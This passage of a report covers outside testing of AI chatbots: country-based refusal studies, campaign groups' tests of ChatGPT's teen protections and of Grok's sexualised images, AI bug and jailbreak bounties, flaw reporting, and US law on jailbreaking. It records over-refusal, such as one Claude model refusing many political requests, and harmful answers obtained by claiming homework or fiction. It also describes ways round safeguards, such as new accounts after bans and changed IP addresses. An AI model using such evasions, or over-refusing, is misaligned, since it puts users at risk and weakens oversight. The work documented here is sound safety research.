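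That does not mean the laws caused the refusals. Two résumés in a paired test can be identical except for the name, but changing the country in a request about a protest also changes the circumstances. A protest in Thailand may be more dangerous than one in Japan, for instance, and a model might refuse for that reason. Taiwan's high refusal rate suggests that political sensitivity also matters. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, but the board warns that models' explanations are not reliable evidence of why they refused. The board says it cannot tell whether the cause was the training data, the developers' rules or both.

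The study also tested models rather than chatbot apps. The board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off their extra safety filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. All the requests were in English and came from Australia. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, begins by saying that "Anthropic's chatbot" would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China, but the study did not test the Claude app. The claim matches the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused nearly half of the requests about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US.

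The same story describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which American researchers varied the language instead of the country. ChatGPT's answer in English was that China is not generally considered a democracy, but its answer in Chinese was that this depends on the definition. The board tested only in English, so it would have missed such differences.

The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the board's findings and got no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. Meta has to respond to the board's policy recommendations for its platforms, but the other developers don't have to answer the board.

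## Campaign groups testing teen accounts and counting Grok's images

Campaign groups cannot force a developer to answer them either, but regulators and courts can, so the groups often take their results to officials. Results from two kinds of test reached officials in 2026. In one, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for invented teenagers to check whether OpenAI's protections for children worked. In the other, they counted the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X, Elon Musk's social network.

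### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, a set of protections and study features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child seems to be in danger.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens that autumn. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes the group's AI director, Robbie Torney, as saying parents would take the announcement to mean that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like a friend and won't simply do the homework. These promises gave the testers ready-made criteria, which many outside tests lack.

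According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the testers had already run their prompts on teen accounts in July and early August. They repeated them after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for directing the teenager to help. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts contained:

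| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Chance probably does not explain the fall in hotline referrals, but it could easily explain the fall from 77% to 74%. Common Sense also accepts that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the new teen mode may not have caused any of these changes. The finding that ChatGPT offered no resource in about a quarter of these answers is more reliable because it does not depend on a comparison. Common Sense requires 95% for the most severe harms, but the figure for suicide and self-harm was 88% in both rounds.

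Any parent can confirm some of the other findings without statistics. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor the child rather than supply answers, but the child can turn this off by deleting "@study" from a message. A child can also change the device's time zone to use ChatGPT during hours when a parent has blocked it.

Common Sense rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version. The rating depends on Common Sense's own judgement of how severe and how likely each harm is. Common Sense also reported that some protections worked, with ChatGPT refusing explicit sexual roleplay and generally not providing methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

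### When parents receive an alert

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent account. They played four teenagers with written backstories. One was suicidal, one was self-harming and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The teenagers described their problems explicitly from the start, but no parent account received an alert.

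Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the launch, one parent account received two alerts, the first three hours and the second three days after the first message that called for help. After the launch, another parent account received two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Common Sense concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

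When Common Sense showed OpenAI a draft, the company offered another explanation, that alerts only start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It later added this to a help page. Common Sense found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours during the test and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group, although only those linked for longer were a fair test. The fresh accounts were also free, while the alerts after the launch came from a paid one.

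The Tech Times UK headline *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than the evidence does, because all 450 prompts came from a single account and a parent does not need a separate alert for every message.

### Four accounts for invented 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a smaller test from October 13 to 16. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method. The researchers opened four free accounts for invented 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. They linked each account to a parent account, waited at least a day, and then asked it the same 30 questions, ten each on eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm. They started a new conversation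 for every question.

The British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian ones received no alert in at least five days of checking. The Irish parent later received a second alert, which warned that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account.

These results count against Common Sense's theory, because two free accounts without weeks of history triggered alerts within minutes. They fit OpenAI's explanation better, but a three-hour delay cannot explain why the other two parents got no alert. The test shows that alerts can fail even when the accounts have been linked for a day. Two failures in four are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the test gives very little information about how often alerts fail. With one account per country, it also cannot show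 that American and Canadian families get worse protection.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the center's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That can only be true if each conversation counts as a case, because parents in half of the families received a warning.

### Which answers counted as harmful

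The center's researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan for an Account* (2026) reports that they counted an answer as harmful if it enabled or encouraged dangerous behaviour, or made it seem normal, even if it included a warning or a crisis number. In one case ChatGPT said it could not design menus around very low calorie limits, but then gave hypothetical examples.

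The researchers returned to the 71 questions that had produced safe answers and spent up to 20 minutes more on each, often claiming the request was for homework or fiction. They got harmful answers to 49 of these, which brought the total to 98 of 120, or 82%.

That 82% is the share of questions that produced a harmful answer at some point, not the share of answers that were harmful. It could not have been lower than 41%, because the researchers retried only the questions ChatGPT had handled safely. When OpenAI paused the Irish account, they counted the unfinished attempts as safe, which worked against their own case.

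The 41% is also less precise than it would be with 120 different questions, because the four accounts asked the same 30. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points if the answers were independent, but closer to 18 if the four accounts tended to get the same kind of answer to each question.

The center found many harmful answers a few weeks after Common Sense had found that ChatGPT generally did not help with such behaviour, but the two groups wrote different prompts and looked for different faults. An answer that gave a hotline number next to dangerous information would pass Common Sense's test of referrals but fail the center's test of harm, while a flat refusal that mentioned no source of help would fail on referrals and pass on harm.

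OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the center's findings, but objected that researchers do not apply the method consistently across AI products. That objection is a good reason not to use these findings to rank ChatGPT against its rivals, but a parent who relied on OpenAI's promises would still want to know that the alerts had failed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes an earlier test, in which the group used the account of an invented girl in Dublin to submit OpenAI's form for EU users to report harmful content.

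### Counting Grok's images

On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok, including by removing their clothes, according to The Independent. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so outsiders could collect them.

The center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the result. The center classified 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised. Each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X, which gives the published total:

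12,995 × 231.07 ≈ 3,002,700

With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for images of children is less certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives the center's estimate as 23,338, which corresponds to 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone makes any total from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible, so the last three digits are not meaningful.

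Mistakes in classification could matter more. If the software sometimes flags an innocent image or misses a sexualised one, the true share is:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the software detected 95% of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be 67%, close to the 65% it flagged. But if it wrongly identified a sexualised child in 0.5% of images, it would flag about 100 of the 20,000 even if none showed one. People therefore need to check the flagged images when counting something this rare. The center described particular images of children, so the true number is not zero.

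The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The center's total is 1.2 million higher, a gap about 40 times the center's sampling error. Much of the gap is probably because the newspaper's estimate was deliberately conservative, left out men and children, and covered nine days rather than 11. Both counts support the claim that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images.

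Neither total is a count of illegal images or of victims. The center did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, and it did not determine whether the people shown had consented. MLex's headline calls all three million images "deepfakes", but the center could not establish that. However, the sample could not include images that users made with Grok but never posted.

### Product changes and investigations

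X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers to undressing people in images on January 14. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the companies blocked the feature in places where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by then or began them soon afterwards. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), Malaysia was among the countries that banned Grok, and governments lifted some bans after the safety measures were introduced.

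The center and the *New York Times* published their totals on January 22, too late to have caused X's restrictions earlier that month. Anyone on X could already see the images, but officials learned from the counts how large the problem had been.

Outsiders could also check part of X's clean-up. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on January 15. After X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open it.

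On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia filed separate lawsuits over Grok. Oregon claims that Musk's companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of children and non-consenting adults (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). Both states accuse the companies of harming consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed the chatbot (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

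Oregon had sued OpenAI the week before, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. According to Newsroom America, the center says its research is helping Oregon in that case and Virginia in its pursuit of Musk's companies. The research for Oregon is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), an earlier test with three invented 13-year-olds. This kind of evidence suits a claim that OpenAI misled parents, because the claim concerns whether the protections worked as advertised. The states can also use the courts to demand OpenAI's own records, as the New York Times did.

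### Simulated users and observed use

The center could measure what Grok's users received because X displayed it. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so Common Sense and the center had to write the teenagers' messages themselves. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* describes its method as simulating how young people use AI. Such a simulation cannot show how many real teenagers ask these questions or what share of them get a dangerous answer.

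Common Sense's invented teenagers are fairly believable. They have family histories, change the subject and contradict themselves. The center's invented 13-year-olds asked 30 separate questions about suicide, drugs and eating disorders in four days, which few real 13-year-olds would do. This doesn't much weaken the findings about harmful answers, since a real child could ask any one of those questions. It could have affected the alerts in either direction, because so many alarming questions should have made the accounts easy to notice but might also have made them look like a test.

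According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents may receive an alert when the company's system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. When no alert arrives, an outsider can't tell whether the software missed the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided not to contact the parent, and these faults need different remedies.

A formal auditor with access to the records could look at both stages by drawing linked teen accounts at random, having clinicians pick out the conversations that warranted an alert, and counting how many parents received one. Three hundred such conversations would be enough to estimate the share of parents alerted to within about 6 percentage points. Strangers would be reading some of the most private messages a child writes, so the auditor would need strict confidentiality rules. Common Sense has asked OpenAI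 to share data and give independent evaluators access before and after release.

### Campaigners and competitors as testers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate is not a neutral tester. Its *ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users. Help us stop it* is a petition against OpenAI, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the group told supporters about its testimony to the New York City Council and asked them for donations. X also sued the group in 2023 over earlier research.

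These motives are a reason to check which questions the group chose and how it defined harm, since its ChatGPT figures depend heavily on both. The motives matter less for Grok, because the group could not choose what users asked for and a newspaper's separate count also exceeded a million. The result for the alerts is the easiest to verify, because anyone with two accounts can repeat the test.

Competitors can also test chatbots with fake teen accounts. Contractors for Meta reportedly used them to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the companion app Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Meta has the money and expertise to test far more thoroughly than a campaign group. But it has a commercial interest in its rivals' failures, and it could keep the results to itself or publish only those that made its own chatbots look safer.

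## How findings reach developers through bounties and flaw reports

Developers can also invite outside testing by offering a bug bounty. Bounties are common in software security, and in 2021 Twitter, now X, tried one for finding bias.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter cropped photos in its feed using a model that predicted which part of a picture people would look at first and kept that part. In October 2020, users complained that the model favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter's study confirmed that the model treated some people unfairly, and the company began showing standard photos uncropped on phones in May 2021, according to Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021).

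The contest that summer asked outsiders to find harms the study had missed. It ran from July 30 to August 6 and was open to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for companies (Twitter, 2021). Entrants got the model and the cropping code, so they could run as many pictures as they liked and see exactly where the model would crop each one. This was far more than black-box access, but the entrants were still outside testers because the same access was open to everyone.

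Four judges scored the entries using a rubric that Twitter had published with the rules. The score depended on the kind of harm, how severe and likely it was, how many people it affected and how well the entrant justified the claim. Twitter paid $7,000 in prizes (Tech Brew, 2021), half of it to the winner.

The winning entry showed that the model favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* adds that the runner-up found a bias against people with white or grey hair, and the third-placed entry a preference for English over Arabic script. According to 9to5Mac, the innovation prize went to a test with emoji in which the model preferred lighter skin tones. Another researcher, in the *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, used photos labelled by household income to look for class bias and found that the model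 preferred expensive objects but cheap rooms.

Earlier tests of the model had concentrated on race and gender, so the contest was good at finding kinds of harm that nobody had checked for. The contest is much weaker evidence that bounties get faults repaired. Twitter had already dropped the cropping tool because of users' complaints, as The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) points out. The company therefore risked little by opening it to outsiders. For products still in use, Tech Monitor advises companies to tell entrants what the company can change afterwards, and how soon.

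### A larger crowd at DEF CON

Twitter announced its winners at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The same conference hosted a much larger exercise in August 2023, when more than 2,200 people spent two and a half days trying to provoke failures in eight language models. They produced over 17,000 conversations. The organisers' full report came out only in 2024, after several of the developers had released newer models.

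The conversations contained many faults, but they did not measure how often ordinary users would encounter one. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, later used the results for a contest with $10,000 in prizes, in which entrants had to predict whether a prompt would lead a model into bias or error.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise in 2024 that had stricter rules. Participants received a document that set out what the model was for and which faults counted. They had to back each report with enough tests to be statistically valid. An independent panel settled disputes, and company bounties rarely offer anything like it.

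### What companies pay for in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for reports of some flaws in their AI products. Microsoft has had an AI bounty since 2023. Several of these programs cover jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for many such requests.

| Program | What it pays for | What it leaves out | Who can enter | Can testers publish? |
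|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws, up to $100,000 before bonuses | Model answers with no security impact, under its 2023 rules | Anyone | Once OpenAI authorises it |
| OpenAI, safety | AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans; up to $7,500 | Jailbreaks and most harmful content | Public, through an application | The launch announcement sets no rule |
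| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, $50,000 | Everything else | Applicants OpenAI accepts | No |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | All model content, including jailbreaks and false answers | Anyone outside sanctioned countries | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | Everything else | Applicants Anthropic accepts or invites | Only with consent, even after a fix |
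| Anthropic, cyber | Nothing, but it accepts jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Other kinds of harm | Anyone | Once both sides agree on timing |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI, leaks of private data, theft of models; up to $20,000 | Harmful content and false answers | Anyone | Yes, in coordination with Google |

None of these programs lists biased answers or copied books among the findings it pays for. They would have paid nothing to Ahmed and colleagues for extracting a Harry Potter novel from Claude, or to the broadcasters for grading 2,709 answers about the news. Anthropic's May 2026 policy gives an email address for reporting safety problems, but its bounty covers only infrastructure and code.

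Companies defend these limits by saying that such faults are hard to fix one at a time. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues were not individual, discrete bugs, TechTarget reported. That fairly describes Twitter's cropping model, which no small patch would have made neutral toward age, script and skin colour. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this defence for jailbreaks, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

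In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws, and it considers other direct risks to users case by case. But researchers still have more incentive to look for security flaws. The safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes higher security rewards, extra money for good reports and a loyalty scheme for regular contributors.

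The safety bounty also requires that a method of hijacking an agent work at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes, but it also excludes rare faults that attackers can trigger by trying repeatedly. If a fault occurs in one attempt out of 100, the chance of triggering it at least once in 300 independent attempts is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from 2026, found that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six flaws and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely reason is that the products were already fairly robust. It's also possible that few people knew about the program or that OpenAI graded reports harshly. OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

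### Filling in a flaw report

Someone whose finding fits no bounty still needs a way to tell the developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports on. Its 34 authors come from software security, machine learning, law and policy.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel list the main fields of a flaw report. The report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and includes tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the report should also state how often it appears for relevant prompts.

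Suppose a Cardiff pharmacist notices that Larkspur, an invented chatbot, sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates medicine leaflets into Welsh. The report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larkspur 3, free web version, used in Britain |
| Time of test | September 20–22, 2026 |
| Flaw | Welsh translations of warnings sometimes omit "not", which reverses the advice |
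| How to reproduce | Ask for translations of the 400 attached sentences, one per conversation; the 12 failures are marked |
| Frequency | 12 of 400 warnings drawn at random from published leaflets, or 3% |
| Policy violated | The developer's published promise that translations preserve safety warnings |
| Tags | Health; accidental; no known injury |
| Other systems | One rival chatbot makes the same mistake |
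| Publication plans | Public notice after 90 days |

Unlike a screenshot on social media, this report has a frequency field, which shows how often the model fails. With 12 failures in 400, the true rate for such leaflets is probably between about 1.7% and 5.2%, and the developer can check the figure by running the same sentences.

The first entry must also be precise. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the location and how the tester reached the model, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Publication plans matter for deciding what to fix first, but of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only those run by Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, asked about them.

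### Triage

The developer then decides how urgent the report is, which security teams call triage. An engineer would first try to reproduce the mistake. Chatbots vary their answers, so a few correct answers don't refute the report. If one of the 12 sentences fails half the time, three reruns will all come out right one time in eight.

The reporter next assesses the flaw's severity. The form that Longpre and colleagues built for FLARE-AI starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. The pharmacist would answer "no" to all three, but the flaw is still serious because a patient could follow a reversed warning.

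A bounty team might still close the report without paying. Anthropic's security bounty excludes the content of its models' outputs, and Google's excludes false answers. OpenAI might treat the flaw as a direct risk to users, but a bounty hunter could not count on that.

### The disclosure delay

Testers often give the developer 90 days before they publish, as Ahmed and colleagues did with the book study. OpenAI's early bounty rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised disclosure, typically within 90 days, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. Under Anthropic's security policy, researchers may not disclose a flaw until they have written confirmation from the company, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation.

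When a repair takes a long time, a tester who can publish after a fixed deadline can put pressure on the developer, while one who needs permission to publish has to keep asking.

The length of the delay should depend on who would benefit from early publication. A method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot would help attackers until the developer blocks it. Attackers would gain little from knowing that Larkspur mistranslates leaflets, while patients could protect themselves at once by asking a pharmacist. A private notice of perhaps a week or two would be enough in that case, and 90 days of silence could leave people following dangerous advice. Longpre and Appel want a coordinating body to set suitable periods for sensitive flaws and handle developers' requests for more time.

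### Telling other developers

Many flaws are transferable, meaning they also occur in similar systems. The pharmacist found the mistake in two chatbots, but it may also occur in a dozen others and in a hospital app built on one of the same models.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitor's model could plausibly have the same fault. The reporter therefore has to contact each company separately. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

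Software security solved much of this problem decades ago with neutral coordinators. One of them, the CERT Coordination Center, has taken reports since 1988 and coordinated fixes among the affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how the center would handle a report about AI. Its experts review the flaw, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, and can issue a public notice with an identification number so that everyone is discussing the same flaw.

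A tester may need permission to report a flaw to other companies. Anthropic's security policy explicitly allows this for similar flaws, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the confidentiality agreements for the biology bounties don't clearly allow it. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be free to warn only the company running the bounty.

### Retesting

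Once the developer announces a fix, the pharmacist should rerun the 12 failed sentences and then 400 new ones. Success on the old sentences alone proves little, because the developer might have corrected only those. The repeat of *Gender Shades* had the same weakness.

Suppose all 400 new translations keep the "not". If the failure rate were still 3%, the chance of that would be 0.97^400, or about one in 200,000, so the rate has clearly fallen. But by the 3/*n* rule, it could still be as high as 0.75%. The pharmacist can report that the fault is much rarer, but can't rule out that it still occurs.

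The pharmacist may also be unable to tell whether the report led to the change. A routine update might have fixed the problem by accident, and the next update could undo a fix that nobody understands.

### How much of this exists

FLARE-AI, a free online form released in July 2026, is the most direct result of the 2025 proposals. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should receive it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design. At release, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

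The broader disclosure programs partly exist. OpenAI's safety bounty goes beyond traditional security, and Anthropic's security policy includes a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Neither company has said the paper was the reason. Of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, nine allowed people who reported flaws to publish their findings, and only three let them stay anonymous.

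AI still has no single coordination center of the kind Longpre and colleagues recommended. The CERT Coordination Center accepts reports about AI through FLARE-AI, and an industry alliance with more than 120 members has proposed a confidential channel for sharing AI security incidents. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance by early August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about such flaws, though the public can't see how much they share.

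### Complaints under the EU's code of practice

In Europe, rights holders have a separate way to reach developers. The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter requires each signatory to name a contact for rights holders and accept their complaints electronically. Collecting societies such as GEMA can complain on their members' behalf.

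A complaint has to be precise, include evidence and concern a breach of the chapter's commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to respect machine-readable instructions barring crawlers and to take proportionate technical measures against outputs that infringe copyright. A songwriter who gets full lyrics from a plain request could send the prompts and answers as evidence that those measures are failing. A newspaper that suspects a crawler of ignoring its instructions would need its own server records instead.

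The company must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless they are plainly unfounded or it has already answered the same complaint from the same rights holder. The chapter sets no fixed deadline and provides no independent referee, but rights holders who complain keep the right to sue. The music publishers' agreement with Anthropic sets stronger requirements for the company's answer and gives the court a stronger role, but it protects only those publishers, while any affected rights holder can use the EU route.

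The complaint procedure in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies only to developers that have accepted it. The listed signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to meet the AI Act's copyright duties in some other way. An author who extracted a novel from Grok could still write to xAI, but could not hold the company to the code's procedure.

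### Payment and independence

Payment attracts people who would not search for flaws for free, and gives them a reason to report what they find. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legal channels, some researchers might sell jailbreaks on the black market. But the developer decides what to pay for, who may take part, whether a finding counts and often who may hear about it.

Secrecy is easiest to defend in biology, where publishing a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 in July, and successful applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. But Anthropic's secrecy terms also cover flaws it has already fixed, which would do much less damage if published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They propose letting researchers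 describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and letting them warn governments and other affected developers before then.

Secrecy also makes an unclaimed reward hard to interpret. The 3/*n* rule can't be applied without the number of tests, and a company that says nobody has won its prize may not say how many people tried or for how long. Ten experts failing after a month's work would be modest evidence of a strong safeguard, but there would be almost no evidence if ten applicants had given up after an hour.

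Grading creates a further conflict of interest, because a developer that accepts a report of a serious jailbreak also admits that its safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both have a stake in the argument. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after reporting a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. But the confidentiality terms they criticise come from the companies themselves.

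Someone who joins a private bounty is hardly an outside tester, because the developer selects them, sets their task and restricts what they can say, much as it would with a contractor. The public gets no audit report. By contrast, Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks offers no payment and requires no non-disclosure agreement. A company can also combine payment with openness, as Twitter did when it paid its contest winners and presented their findings in public two days after the contest closed.

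## The legal risks of testing without permission

Unlike bounty hunters who follow the rules, most outside testers don't have the developer's permission to test. Some break the company's terms of service, for example by using jailbreaks or opening accounts for invented teenagers. The company can close their accounts, and US law gives it several possible grounds for suing them. In 2024, researchers asked the US government to remove one of those grounds. It refused, mostly because it thought the law in question probably didn't cover their testing.

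### Section 1201

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, partly to deter piracy of digital films, music and books. Section 1201 of the act generally makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. A measure, such as a password, meets this definition if users normally have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or impairing the measure, without that authority.

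The section can make it illegal to break a digital lock even when the use that follows is lawful, so Congress created a process for temporary exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office considers petitions, and the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on its advice. Petitioners have to show that the ban is harming lawful uses of a particular kind of work, or is likely to in the next three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Office recommended more than two dozen.

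One existing exemption protects good-faith security research. It clearly covers someone looking for flaws that would let an attacker steal data from a program, but researchers were unsure whether it covered someone testing a chatbot for racial bias or copied books.

### What the researchers asked for

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The bounty platform HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, asked the Copyright Office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and sexual images. A group of academics supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also supported them, in letters to the Office about the value of such research.

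The supporters said researchers were avoiding some projects because they feared losing their accounts or being sued. They also argued that testing rarely copies more than a small part of an AI system and doesn't replace it in the market.

The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app makers), the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. None of them was itself a chatbot developer. The disc licensing bodies said manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, and worried that a broad exemption could let people break the encryption on films and call it AI research. The opponents also argued that the researchers had not identified any digital lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

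### Why the Copyright Office refused

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) largely accepted that last argument. The Office first narrowed the request to hosted services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because supporters had given no example of section 1201 hindering research on downloadable models. It agreed that the research was valuable and probably fair use. It then examined the three obstacles the researchers had described.

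| Obstacle | How testers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | A login does control access, but most courts that have considered the question say that using valid credentials is not circumvention |
| Rate limits | Pausing between requests, or changing internet addresses | The limit requires users to hold back, not to supply anything; pausing is a way of complying with it |
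| Safeguards against harmful answers | Jailbreak prompts, or further training of the model | No key or process is needed to get past them, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

OpenAI's documentation taught users how to space out requests, so the Office could hardly treat that technique as breaking a digital lock. The safeguards did not work much like locks either, since in one study the Office cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though the researchers had not tried to evade them. Hacking into a login system could still break the law, but the supporters had not proposed to do that.

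The Office also found no evidence that section 1201 had stopped any particular project. The supporters cited a study of jailbreaks whose researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated failed attempts got accounts suspended. But the researchers did not say they feared a lawsuit, and reported no such trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Office said supporters did not necessarily need to show that anyone had been threatened with legal action, but that the lack of any concrete example counted against them.

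It also warned that if the government exempted some AI research from section 1201, companies could argue that any testing outside the exemption was illegal, when it probably was not.

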